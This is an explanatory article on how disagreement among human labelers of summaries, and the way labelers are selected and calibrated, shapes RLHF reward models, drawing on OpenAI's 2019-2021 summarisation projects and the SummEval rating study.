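# Disagreement among labelers of summaries, and how their selection and training shape the model

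## How judgements of summaries become a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People read two texts that a model wrote for the same input and choose the better one. Further training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of text they chose. Researchers had used RLHF to train models that summarise before ChatGPT made the method famous.

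Labelers are workers whom a company or research team pays to judge or write text for training or testing a model. Other writers call them raters, annotators or coders. Two labelers comparing the same pair of summaries choose differently in roughly a quarter of cases, so what the model learns depends on which labelers the team hired, what it told them to look for, and how it handled their disagreements.

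RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides that process into instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Summaries have no single correct answer to check against, so training a model to write good ones still depends on someone's judgement.

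### From a comparison to a score

A developer could collect examples of good summaries and train a model to imitate them. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that this never requires anyone to define what makes a summary good. With RLHF, developers approach the definition indirectly. They assume that people have a hidden scoring function, and they treat people's choices as evidence of what that function is.

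The standard version for summaries comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a project at OpenAI. They worked with the TL;DR dataset, a collection of posts from the discussion site Reddit to which the authors had attached their own short summaries ("too long; didn't read"). About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. Here is an invented one in that vein:

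> I lent my roommate my car for a weekend and it came back with a dent in the rear door. She says the dent was already there, but the door is fine in my photos from the week before. The garage wants $600, which I don't have. We've been friends for eight years and share a lease until August. How do I bring this up without a fight?

A model that has learned to imitate the authors' summaries produces two candidates.

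> **A.** My roommate borrowed my car and dented the door. She denies it, but I have photos from the week before. The repair costs $600 and I can't afford it.

> **B.** I lent my car to my roommate, a friend of eight years, and it came back dented. How do I bring it up without a fight?

A labeler reads a post and two summaries of it, then chooses the summary they think is better. This choice is a comparison, a judgement of which of two or more outputs for the same input is better. The team collects many thousands of comparisons on different posts.

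Next comes the reward model, which gives any summary a score that predicts what labelers prefer. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the same imitation-trained model, adding a layer that outputs a single number, r. They then adjusted the model's parameters to make this quantity small, on average, over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

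The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the score difference can serve as the model's estimate of the probability that a labeler will choose the first summary over the second. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training adjusts the scores much more strongly, pushing them towards each other. Adding five points to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

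When four labelers compare the same pair and three choose A, the three choices widen the gap between the scores and the fourth narrows it. The average loss is lowest where σ of the score difference equals the share of labelers who chose A, 0.75, which puts A ahead by log 3, or about 1.1 points. If the labelers split two against two, the loss is lowest when both summaries get the same score. A more even split therefore produces a narrower gap, but the gap reflects only the proportion of labelers on each side. It is the same whether the dissenting labeler misread the post or had a good reason to prefer B.

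Even the proportion can be lost before training starts. Teams that collect several judgements of one item often combine them into a single training label, usually by majority vote, in a step called aggregation. A three-to-one vote for A then enters the training data simply as a win for A, and that item no longer keeps the gap at 1.1. When only one labeler judges each comparison, as was the case for most comparisons at OpenAI, no single item shows a split, and the disagreement remains in the data as conflicting choices across similar posts.

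The last stage trains the policy, the model that actually writes the summaries. It starts as a copy of the imitation-trained model, writes a summary, receives a score from the reward model, and changes so as to score higher next time. Left alone, this process would drift towards odd texts on which the reward model's scores mean little, since no labeler ever judged anything like them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

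$$R = r(\text{summary}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{policy}}(\text{summary})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{summary})}$$

The fraction measures how many times more likely the summary has become than under the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from that model. In the main runs β was 0.05, so a summary that had become twenty times more likely lost only 0.15 points.

The low price matters for disagreement. If training could maximise R perfectly, the odds of writing A over B would grow by a factor of e raised to the score gap divided by β. With a gap of log 3 and β at 0.05, that is 3 to the 20th power, about 3.5 billion. Real training stops far short of this optimum. Still, there is no reason to expect that a three-to-one split among labelers will yield a model that writes the A kind of summary three times in four. It will tend to write the A kind nearly always. (What the reward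 model learns when the labelers belong to groups with different tastes is a harder problem, with a theory of its own.)

### What the labelers have to weigh

Summary A includes the denial, the photos and the price. Summary B leaves all of these out, but it is shorter and includes the question the author wrote the post to ask. Which summary is better?

OpenAI's instructions listed six dimensions for judging summaries: essence (is the summary a good representation of the post?), clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Labelers were to give more weight to those near the top of the list. The researchers told them that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and that they would learn how through practice and feedback. Because the instructions didn't specify how to trade coverage against brevity, labelers had to learn this from the researchers' feedback.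 The researchers' own choice on a given pair of summaries served as the reference judgement, which is the choice a project scores its labelers against. Calibration is the training and feedback that bring labelers' choices closer to the reference judgement.

Stiennon and colleagues chose how much weight labelers should give each aspect of quality, and they changed those weights with the material. When labelers moved from Reddit posts to news articles, the researchers asked them to care less about fluid sentences and about whether the summary matched the intent of the original. The researchers also limited length, keeping only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They acknowledged that even within that range, any judgement of quality involves an arbitrary choice about how much more a summary should cover to justify a few extra words.

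More recent definitions separate the dimensions more carefully but do not remove the problem. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, which scores informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness from 1 to 5. Its rules keep the scores separate, so that length does not lower a summary's coherence score and poor grammar does not lower its conciseness score. The judge must then rank the summaries overall, which again requires trading one dimension against another.

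Decades ago, Karen Spärck Jones traced the difficulty to the purpose of a summary. In *Automatic summarising* she argued that purpose, which she divided into situation, audience and use, matters most in summarising and is also the basis for evaluating the result. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) applies this idea by asking users which of two summaries would serve them better for finding a document again, previewing it, replacing it, refreshing their memory of it, or prompting them to read it. The roommate post shows why the answers might differ. Someone scrolling through a forum to decide what to open is probably better off with B, while someone who will never open the post learns more from A. Stiennon and colleagues settled this for their project by defining quality as how faithfully a summary conveys the post to a reader who has only the summary. That definition favours A,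 though a labeler could fairly object that A doesn't mention that the author was asking for advice.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people make the same choice. The pair can be two labelers, a labeler and a researcher, or two researchers, and the rate measures something different in each case. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. With two options, a labeler who chose at random would agree with anyone half the time, so the useful part of the scale runs from 50% to 100%.

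The agreement expected by chance depends on the design of the task, so raw rates are hard to compare across studies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons. Adding a third option, such as "tie", lowers the agreement that random choice would produce from a half to a third. Uneven categories raise it. If 95% of items belong in one category, two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed rate of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

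Chance-corrected agreement takes the floor out. Write A_o for the observed agreement and A_e for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The numerator is the two labelers' actual agreement above chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached above chance. For Cohen's kappa, A_e, the agreement expected by chance, is calculated from how often each person used each category. If two labelers agree on 80% of comparisons and each chooses the left-hand summary half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.44 on the same assumption.

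Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, but it can handle messier data. Its formula is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. If labelers mark their preference on a nine-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", squared distances count a 2 against a 3 as 1 and a 2 against an 8 as 36, whereas ordinary kappa would treat the two cases alike. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) explain in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* that alpha also works with any number of labelers and with missing ratings, provided that each item has at least two ratings. Missing ratings are normal in labeling projects because few labelers see every item. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. By a popular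 convention, values above 0.6 are "substantial", but Zapf and colleagues advise caution with such cut-offs because the values depend heavily on how common each category is.

Labelers can agree with each other and still be wrong because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers may share a prejudice. Calibration makes this a practical concern for summaries. Labelers whom a team has trained towards one reference judgement will agree more with each other. The increase shows that the training worked, but not that the researchers had a better idea of a good summary than the labelers did.

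### Three readings of a disagreement

Suppose one labeler chooses A and another chooses B. There are at least three things that may have happened.

One of them may have made a mistake. Perhaps the labeler who chose B skimmed the post, missed the sentence about the photos, and concluded that the photos in A were made up. The instructions required labelers to check accuracy against the post, and a second look would change this labeler's choice.

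The instructions may not have said whether a summary must include the author's question. Both labelers read carefully and noticed that A lacks it. One took "purpose" to mean that a summary of a request for advice must contain the request, while the other thought that reporting the situation was enough. Adding one sentence to the instructions would resolve the disagreement.

Two labelers may also disagree because they want different things from a summary. One may want the whole story, while the other wants the gist in as few words as possible. Even if they discussed a pair of summaries and understood each other completely, they could still choose differently.

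Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call these error, ambiguity and subjectivity. They add two more problems. The data may not contain the answer, as when A states that the roommate dented the door but nothing in the post proves that she did. Or the judgement may come from the wrong source, as when a worker submits a chatbot's choices on a task meant to capture human preferences. For errors, they recommend retraining labelers, giving them feedback or removing them. For both ambiguity and subjectivity, they list better instructions and a refined labeling scheme as remedies.

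Labelers may disagree because the instructions have a gap or because their tastes differ. A new rule, such as "prefer the shorter summary unless it omits a main event", will raise agreement in both cases. It fills the gap in the first case, but in the second it requires some labelers to report the researchers' preference instead of their own. That may be reasonable if the researchers know who will read the summaries and why. It is still a choice about what the model should do, though the higher agreement rate will make it look like an improvement in data quality.

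The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether labelers disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. If every pair of summaries has a right answer and each labeler independently misses it about 15% of the time, two labelers will agree on roughly 75% of pairs. They will also agree on 75% if labelers make no mistakes but all share the same preference on half of the pairs and are evenly split on the other half. Better training could remove nearly all of the disagreement in the first case but none of it in the second.

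Asking a labeler to judge the same summaries twice would help separate mistakes from settled preferences, since someone who made a mistake will often choose differently the second time, while someone with a settled preference should not. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers have proposed repeat ratings for this purpose, but almost nobody collects them. One count found them in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a related distinction between random and systematic variation, and only the systematic kind gives a model something to learn. Errors from skimming a sentence are random, but a consistent preference for short summaries is systematic, and a dataset that records each person's judgements separately (labeler-level data) would reveal it.

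Standard practice leans towards the first reading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Diverging Preferences* that the usual ways of training reward models treat disagreement as noise to average away. They studied chatbot answers, not summaries, and sorted the causes of disagreement into underspecified requests, response style, refusals and errors. Refusals hardly arise when summarising a post about a dented car, but differences over style do, since style includes how much detail a reader wants, which is what separates A from B.

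If some labelers disagree because they want different things, somebody has to decide whose wants the model will serve. Stiennon and colleagues raised this issue when discussing the broader impacts of their work. They called deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward" and were content to let researchers' labels set the standard. They thought this would probably be inappropriate for tasks where people might disagree about the correct behaviour. For those tasks, they thought members of the groups that the technology affects should help to define good behaviour, and developers should hire them as labelers to reinforce it. Yet in an appendix to the same paper, they attributed much of the noise in their data to summary comparisons being "quite difficult and subjective", so it is unclear whether, by their own reasoning, researchers' labels should set the standard for summaries.

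## Records of three summarisation projects, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI trained three summarising models on people's comparisons, with many of the same researchers on each project. For each one, they published the instructions they gave labelers, some account of how they supervised the labelers, and figures for agreement. In the first project, labelers rewarded a kind of summary that the researchers hadn't wanted. The second project was in large part a response to that failure, and the third reused the second's methods and many of its labelers.

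### 2019: labelers who chose copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers saw a text with four summaries and chose the best one. The main model for each dataset was trained on 60,000 of these choices. The team included the usual first stage, training the model to imitate human summaries, only in a variant.

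The team worked with labelers through Scale AI, a labeling company, and gave it short instructions and about 100 comparisons that the authors had made themselves. Software then sent out each text with its four summaries and received the number of the one the labeler chose. The instructions for Reddit posts are a few lines long. Under them, a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad one includes information that isn't in the post. For news, quotations also had to match the article word for word. Elsewhere in the paper, Ziegler and colleagues write that they told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but the printed instructions don't mention redundancy, and neither account mentions copying.

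Scale handled quality control. It taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected a large set of items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into its freelancers' work and removed the freelancers who did badly on them. Day to day, Scale therefore judged freelancers against the answers the trusted labelers agreed on, and only sometimes checked those answers against the authors' own choices. If the trusted labelers had a bad habit, this screening would have spread the habit instead of catching it.

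The team collected labels online, meaning that labelers judged the model's summaries while it was still training, and the team kept retraining the reward model on their answers. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model had written the summaries. This schedule left little time for checking, so by the time Scale identified a weak labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

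To measure agreement, the team had five different labelers answer 5% of the questions, and two authors later judged a sample of 100 of these. On Reddit posts, the authors agreed with each other 61% of the time and labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time, but an author and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. Random choice among four summaries would give 25%, so the last figure corresponds to a kappa of (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.17. (The main text of the paper gives author–labeler agreement as 46%. In the full results, that is the figure for pairs of labelers.)

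Labelers agreed with each other on summaries more than they agreed with the authors, which is a bad sign. The same project had a simpler task, in which labelers chose the happiest continuation of a passage from a book. There, they agreed with the authors 44% of the time and with each other 38% of the time, as one would expect if everybody had the same goal and the labelers were just less careful. The reversed order on summaries suggests that the labelers shared a standard that the authors did not. The margins of error run from two to five points, so the eight-point gap on summaries is suggestive but could be chance.

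The trained model copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 98% of those in its news summaries, whole from the source. Its Reddit summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". When three labelers compared the model's summary with one written by a person, the majority chose the model's for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

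Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original model sometimes copied, its summaries were accurate when it did, and labelers rewarded accuracy, so training reinforced copying. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries. For news, the counts were 29 and 19.

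But that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which OpenAI's researchers thought were accurate and captured the overall message better. Their other explanation is that labelers were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source takes seconds, so a labeler who wants to work fast can follow the rule OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it."

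The researchers inferred this shortcut from the results and don't report seeing anyone use it. A finding from their next project makes it a less convincing explanation for news. In 2020, labelers whom the team had trained and paid by the hour, and who had less reason to rush, also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary, rating them 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. Length explained some of this preference, since the copied sentences were about 50% longer, but a small preference remained after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for it. They then reviewed 143 of the comparisons, including 20 in which labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. (News sites write the reference summaries as "highlights" for readers who have already seen the headline.) Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 contained information that wasn't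 in it, and the researchers decided that the labelers had been reasonable.

So some of the 2019 judgements on news articles that looked hasty may have been fair, because the reference summaries were poor. The 2019 judgements on Reddit posts are harder to defend this way, because the 2020 labelers gave low marks to summaries that just copied a post's opening sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues also attributed the disagreement to the task of choosing among four summaries. Each summary usually had some fault, and even when the researchers tried to do the task honestly themselves, they found it hard to weigh different faults consistently. They suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

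### 2020: bringing labelers round to the researchers' view

Stiennon and colleagues treated the 2019 result as a failure of data quality and put a lot of effort into supervising labelers. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of the second project, reports about 80 contractors, all paid by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged. The team found them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and built its own website for the work.

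The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and hired a small number of labelers to do the same. They talked through the disagreements, then used those discussions to draft written criteria for everyone else. Labelers who joined later could ask questions about the criteria, but this small group had already settled the main ones.

New labelers were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who met minimum standards for both speed and agreement with the researchers.

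In the main work, a labeler first read each summary without having seen the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which the team called a "naive interpretation". For example, Summary A of the roommate post mentions "photos from the week before". Someone who has read the post knows that the photos show an undamaged door and probably won't notice that the summary leaves this out, while someone who hasn't may wonder what they show. The labeler then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, which ran from confidence that one summary was better to confidence that the other was.

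Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to calculate agreement rates and show labelers where they had disagreed. The researchers also judged some comparisons themselves and calculated how confident each labeler had to be for their choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. To choose among several trained reward models, the team tested them only on choices above this confidence threshold. The researchers' own judgement therefore influenced both the training of labelers and the choice of reward model.

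Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video call. The team kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. (OpenAI later used agreement with researchers as one test when it screened labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.)

The researchers also worried about labeler drift, their term for a gradual change in the criteria labelers apply as they gain experience or as new people join. In most batches they included some comparisons between summaries from the same imitation-trained model and the Reddit posters' own summaries, and the share of each that labelers preferred stayed about the same throughout. This is some evidence against large changes, but labelers could have come to care more about coverage and less about accuracy without changing that share. The check also can't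 show how much onboarding had already changed their criteria, because it covers only people who had passed.

#### What the criteria left open

One published example shows how much the team's six ranked criteria left to the labeler's judgment. A woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. She fears she'll cry in front of her future mother-in-law, and she is having trouble getting her bridesmaids together. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. It covers both problems, but she never mentions the first of those doubts. The other says only that she thinks she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

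The ranking puts essence before accuracy, which supports the majority here. But it was only a rough guide, so it's hard to say that the other three made a mistake. The researchers picked this case out of ten to show the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't a typical comparison.

A separate set of instructions, for rating summaries from 1 to 7, was more definite than the list used by the labelers who made comparisons. Any statement that wasn't in the post, however small, limited the accuracy score to at most 5. Good coverage included matching the purpose of the post, "e.g. to ask for advice". Under that rule, Summary A of the roommate post would lose marks for omitting the author's question.

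#### Who answered the survey

The team ran an optional, anonymous survey of its labelers, and 21 responded. About 62% were women. About 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and the rest were from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. About 43% described themselves as White and 24% as Southeast Asian. Two thirds were under 40, nobody was 60 or older, and about 86% had at least an undergraduate degree.

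The survey drew 21 answers from about 80 contractors, so its results could easily be unrepresentative. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers could not match them to anyone's choices to see whether background affected the labels. The survey also covered only the labelers, although the researchers' choices set the standard that labelers had to meet.

### How to read the 2020 agreement rates

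Labelers chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so the numbers in brackets are corrected for chance, assuming each summary was equally likely to be chosen.

| Project (Reddit posts) | Two labelers | Labeler and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, four options | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, two options | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |

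After correcting for chance, researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 as in 2019 (right-hand column), while agreement between labelers and researchers roughly tripled. The task had probably not become much clearer. This is what one would expect if the new procedures mainly brought labelers closer to the researchers' way of judging. The figures for the two years are only roughly comparable, because the summaries came from different models and the 2020 team left out any comparison where someone had no preference.

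The 77% covers only comparisons between two summaries by the same small imitation-trained model. The team chose these because researchers had judged more of them than of any other kind. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time across the whole training set. The rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

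Labelers matched researchers more often than researchers matched each other (73%) or labelers matched each other (69%) on the same kind of comparison. This is odd, because agreement between two groups would not normally be higher than agreement within both of them if everyone had judged the same items independently. But the three figures probably come from partly different items, and the researchers' 73% has a margin of error of four points, so it is safer to conclude that labelers matched researchers about as well as researchers matched each other.

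#### A simple model of error

If every comparison has a right answer and each person independently finds it with probability p, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The labelers' 72% gives p of about 0.83, so on this model each labeler is wrong on roughly one comparison in six. Now let three labelers vote. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

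$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

If labelers and researchers are each right 83% of the time, the majority vote of three labelers is right about 92% of the time. A researcher will agree with this vote when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%. This prediction, from a model with one parameter, is very close to the data, in which majority voting raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

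The 77% agreement between researchers and the majority vote of three labelers suggests that, on most comparisons, a clear majority of people leaned one way. Two people would also agree 72% of the time if everyone shared a preference on 44% of comparisons and opinion on the rest was evenly divided. But voting would not then raise agreement with a researcher above 72%, because the majority choice of three people drawn from an evenly divided group is as random as one person's choice. If labelers and researchers hold the same range of opinions, any mixture of easy and hard comparisons must give a figure between this 72% and the 78% from the simple model, and the observed 77% is near the top of that range. The paper gives no margin of error for the 77%, and an error of two or three points would weaken this argument. However, a second set of figures in the paper also supports it. On comparisons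 between summaries from the small model, votes by three or more labelers matched researchers about 84% of the time, against 78% for single labelers.

The match can't show that the minority was wrong. Suppose nobody ever makes a mistake, but five people in six want a summary to cover as much as possible and one in six wants it short, and every comparison sets a fuller summary against a shorter one. Two people picked at random will agree 72% of the time, and a vote of three will match a randomly chosen researcher 78% of the time, as before. These rates depend only on the size of the majority. Voting in this group would raise the agreement rate and make the people who want short summaries lose nearly every time, but it would not correct any errors.

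Working alone, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion would not have helped this much if their tastes had been firmly opposed, so many of the original disagreements probably came from overlooked details or different readings of the criteria. However, colleagues trying to agree on a standard for a shared project also have reasons to give way, and the comparisons they chose to discuss may not have been typical.

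Cleaning the data didn't help. Low-confidence choices were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model still did better with them than without them. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the rest didn't help either. This fits the idea that much of the disagreement was random error, because a person who is right 65% of the time still adds some information. The team had already let the weakest labelers go, so the result doesn't show that dismissing them was pointless. In the end the researchers mostly collected one label per comparison, because they thought it was more useful to add comparisons than to check each one more thoroughly. They released nearly 65,000 comparisons, which Gooding and Mansoor later used in retraining experiments.

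### Traces of the labelers in the 2020 model

The labelers preferred the larger of the two main models' summaries to the Reddit authors' own about 70% of the time. These labelers came from the same pool that had trained the model. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of test "perilous" because it shows that a model has learned to satisfy its labelers, not that the labelers wanted the right thing. Stiennon and colleagues were in a better position because their labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time in these final tests. The researchers would therefore have endorsed much of the result, but this agreement doesn't show whether Reddit users would have.

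Labelers tended to favour longer summaries, so the model learned to write close to the 48-token limit. This is the clearest case of a labeler preference passing to the model. Adjusting for length lowered the model's success rate against the human summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

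The reward model exaggerated this preference. The team asked labelers to edit some summaries to improve them, then showed the original and edited versions to other labelers and to the reward model. When the edit made the summary longer, both the labelers and the reward model preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the labelers still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so less than two thirds of the time. The reward model was worse than the labelers at recognising when a shorter summary was better.

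The researchers also tested requests for advice by adding "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for help. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, and the larger model did so only about a quarter of the time. Labelers had been instructed to look for summaries that served the purpose of the post, and most posts in the dataset came from relationship forums, where people usually want advice. The smaller model seems to have learned to reward the phrase whether or not it suited the post.

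### 2021: summaries of whole books

A labeler can check a summary of a Reddit post in a minute or two, but has to read a whole novel to check a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by dividing the task into steps. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. During training, labelers judged one step at a time and compared each summary only with the text the model had been given for that step.

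The team rehired many of the 2020 labelers, again paying by the hour and providing extensive onboarding. All the labelers were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. Quality control relied more on fellow labelers than before. A second labeler often gave detailed comments on a piece of work, and the first could respond. Researchers and labelers also talked frequently on Slack.

The guidelines had changed since 2020. They listed three main criteria: coverage (including everything important and leaving out minor details), accuracy (being faithful to the passage), and coherence (making sense to someone who hadn't read it). A fourth, abstraction, meant conveying larger themes instead of a list of events, and labelers were to decide for themselves how much it mattered. Other rules settled matters of style that labelers might otherwise have disagreed about. For instance, labelers were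 to prefer summaries written in the present tense, with uncertainty marked in square brackets.

The biggest change concerned length. Because the 2020 labelers had favoured longer summaries, Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge how good each summary was for its length. If one had 100 tokens and the other 200, labelers were to imagine that these were fixed budgets and say which summary used its budget better. The team reports that length then had an insignificant effect on quality ratings. The instruction probably helped, but the texts and models had also changed, and nobody gave a second group of labelers the old instructions for comparison.

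This rule moves the choice of summary length from labelers to developers, which removes a common source of disagreement from the labels. Labelers judge only how good a summary is for its length, so someone who always prefers the 100-token version can't express that preference by choosing it.

For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and assigned two labelers to each. Each labeler read the whole book, which took more than 12 hours on average, and wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and several by different versions of the model. The two labelers agreed on which of the model's summaries was better nearly 80% of the time.

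This is higher than the 72% from 2020, but better guidelines aren't the only possible reason. The summaries came from models of two sizes, each trained in three ways, and some were much worse than others. In 2020, agreement had also reached 80% or more on the easiest comparisons. Many of the readers were experienced, and each had just spent hours on the book and had to decide what a summary should contain. With only two readers per book, there is no way to tell whether a disagreement was one reader's mistake or a common difference of opinion.

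Wu and colleagues found that some disagreement came from the source text and had little to do with the labelers. At the higher steps, this text was made up of summaries that a model had written, and labelers agreed less often when they rated it as less coherent. The paper describes a case from *Pride and Prejudice* where a character asks for another's hand for a dance, and the model, which was given only that passage, writes that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler who had read only the same passage would struggle to catch the mistake. More training would not help the model or the labeler much, because the information they need is elsewhere in the book.

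### What changed between 2019 and 2020

The difference in copying between the first two projects may not come from labeler training. The team had little contact with labelers in 2019 and got a model that copied, then trained them closely in 2020 and got a model that wrote in its own words. But the larger 2020 model started from an imitation-trained model that already shared only 49% of its word pairs with the post, and its own share was only slightly lower, at about 46%.

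But the team changed many other things in the same year. The models grew from 774 million parameters to 1.3 and 6.7 billion. Labelers chose between two summaries instead of four. The team replaced online collection with large batches, which gave them time to check the labels before using them. They used only posts from forums that a general reader could understand, set a tighter limit on length, and altered the training algorithm. They also started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries.

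The rise in agreement between labelers and researchers is the better evidence that the new procedures worked, because agreement among the researchers hardly changed. The rise may have happened because labelers learned from the feedback, because hourly pay gave them time to read properly, or because the team kept the people who already judged summaries the way it did. Keeping those people would have raised agreement even if nobody had learned anything. Separating learning from selection would require agreement rates for the same people before and after their training.

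The 2020 model may instead have copied less because it was first trained to imitate human summaries. In the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues had tried this in a variant, using the same labeling company and instructions as for their main model. Copied sentences fell from 71% in the main model to 6% in the variant on Reddit posts, and from 98% to 30% on news. The labelers still liked copied sentences, and chose the main model over the variant for 80% of posts and 74% of articles. The 2020 model might therefore have copied much less even if Scale's original freelancers had done all the labeling.

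## Studies in which many people rate the same summaries

OpenAI collected only one judgement for most of its comparisons, so its data give little evidence of which summaries people disagree about or why. Researchers who test summarisation systems usually ask several people to score the same summary, often on separate qualities such as fluency and coverage. They use the scores to rank systems rather than train them. But their raters judge summaries much as OpenAI's labelers did, and separate scores show which qualities the raters disagree about.

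### Which qualities divide raters

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with summaries of each by 16 models. Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- coherence: do the sentences build into an organised whole?
- consistency: does everything in the summary follow from the article?
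- fluency: are the individual sentences well written?
- relevance: does the summary include the important content and leave out the rest?

The experts had all written about summarisation, two of them in conference papers and one in a thesis.

The crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts), so a team choosing labelers by agreement alone would have chosen the crowd. But the crowd's average scores barely correlated with the experts'. In the examples that Fabbri and colleagues inspected, the crowd had missed things. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped, contained the words "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since it was badly written but true. The crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that crowd workers formed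 one overall impression of a summary and let it influence all four scores.

In a second round, an expert whose score was more than two points away from a colleague's had to re-examine the summary if the other two experts were within a point of each other. If there was no clear outlier, all three re-examined it. They could see each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that this could pull scores towards the average, and they encouraged the experts to stay critical and discuss contested cases. Still, an expert who had noticed an error that the other two missed would have had to reconsider.

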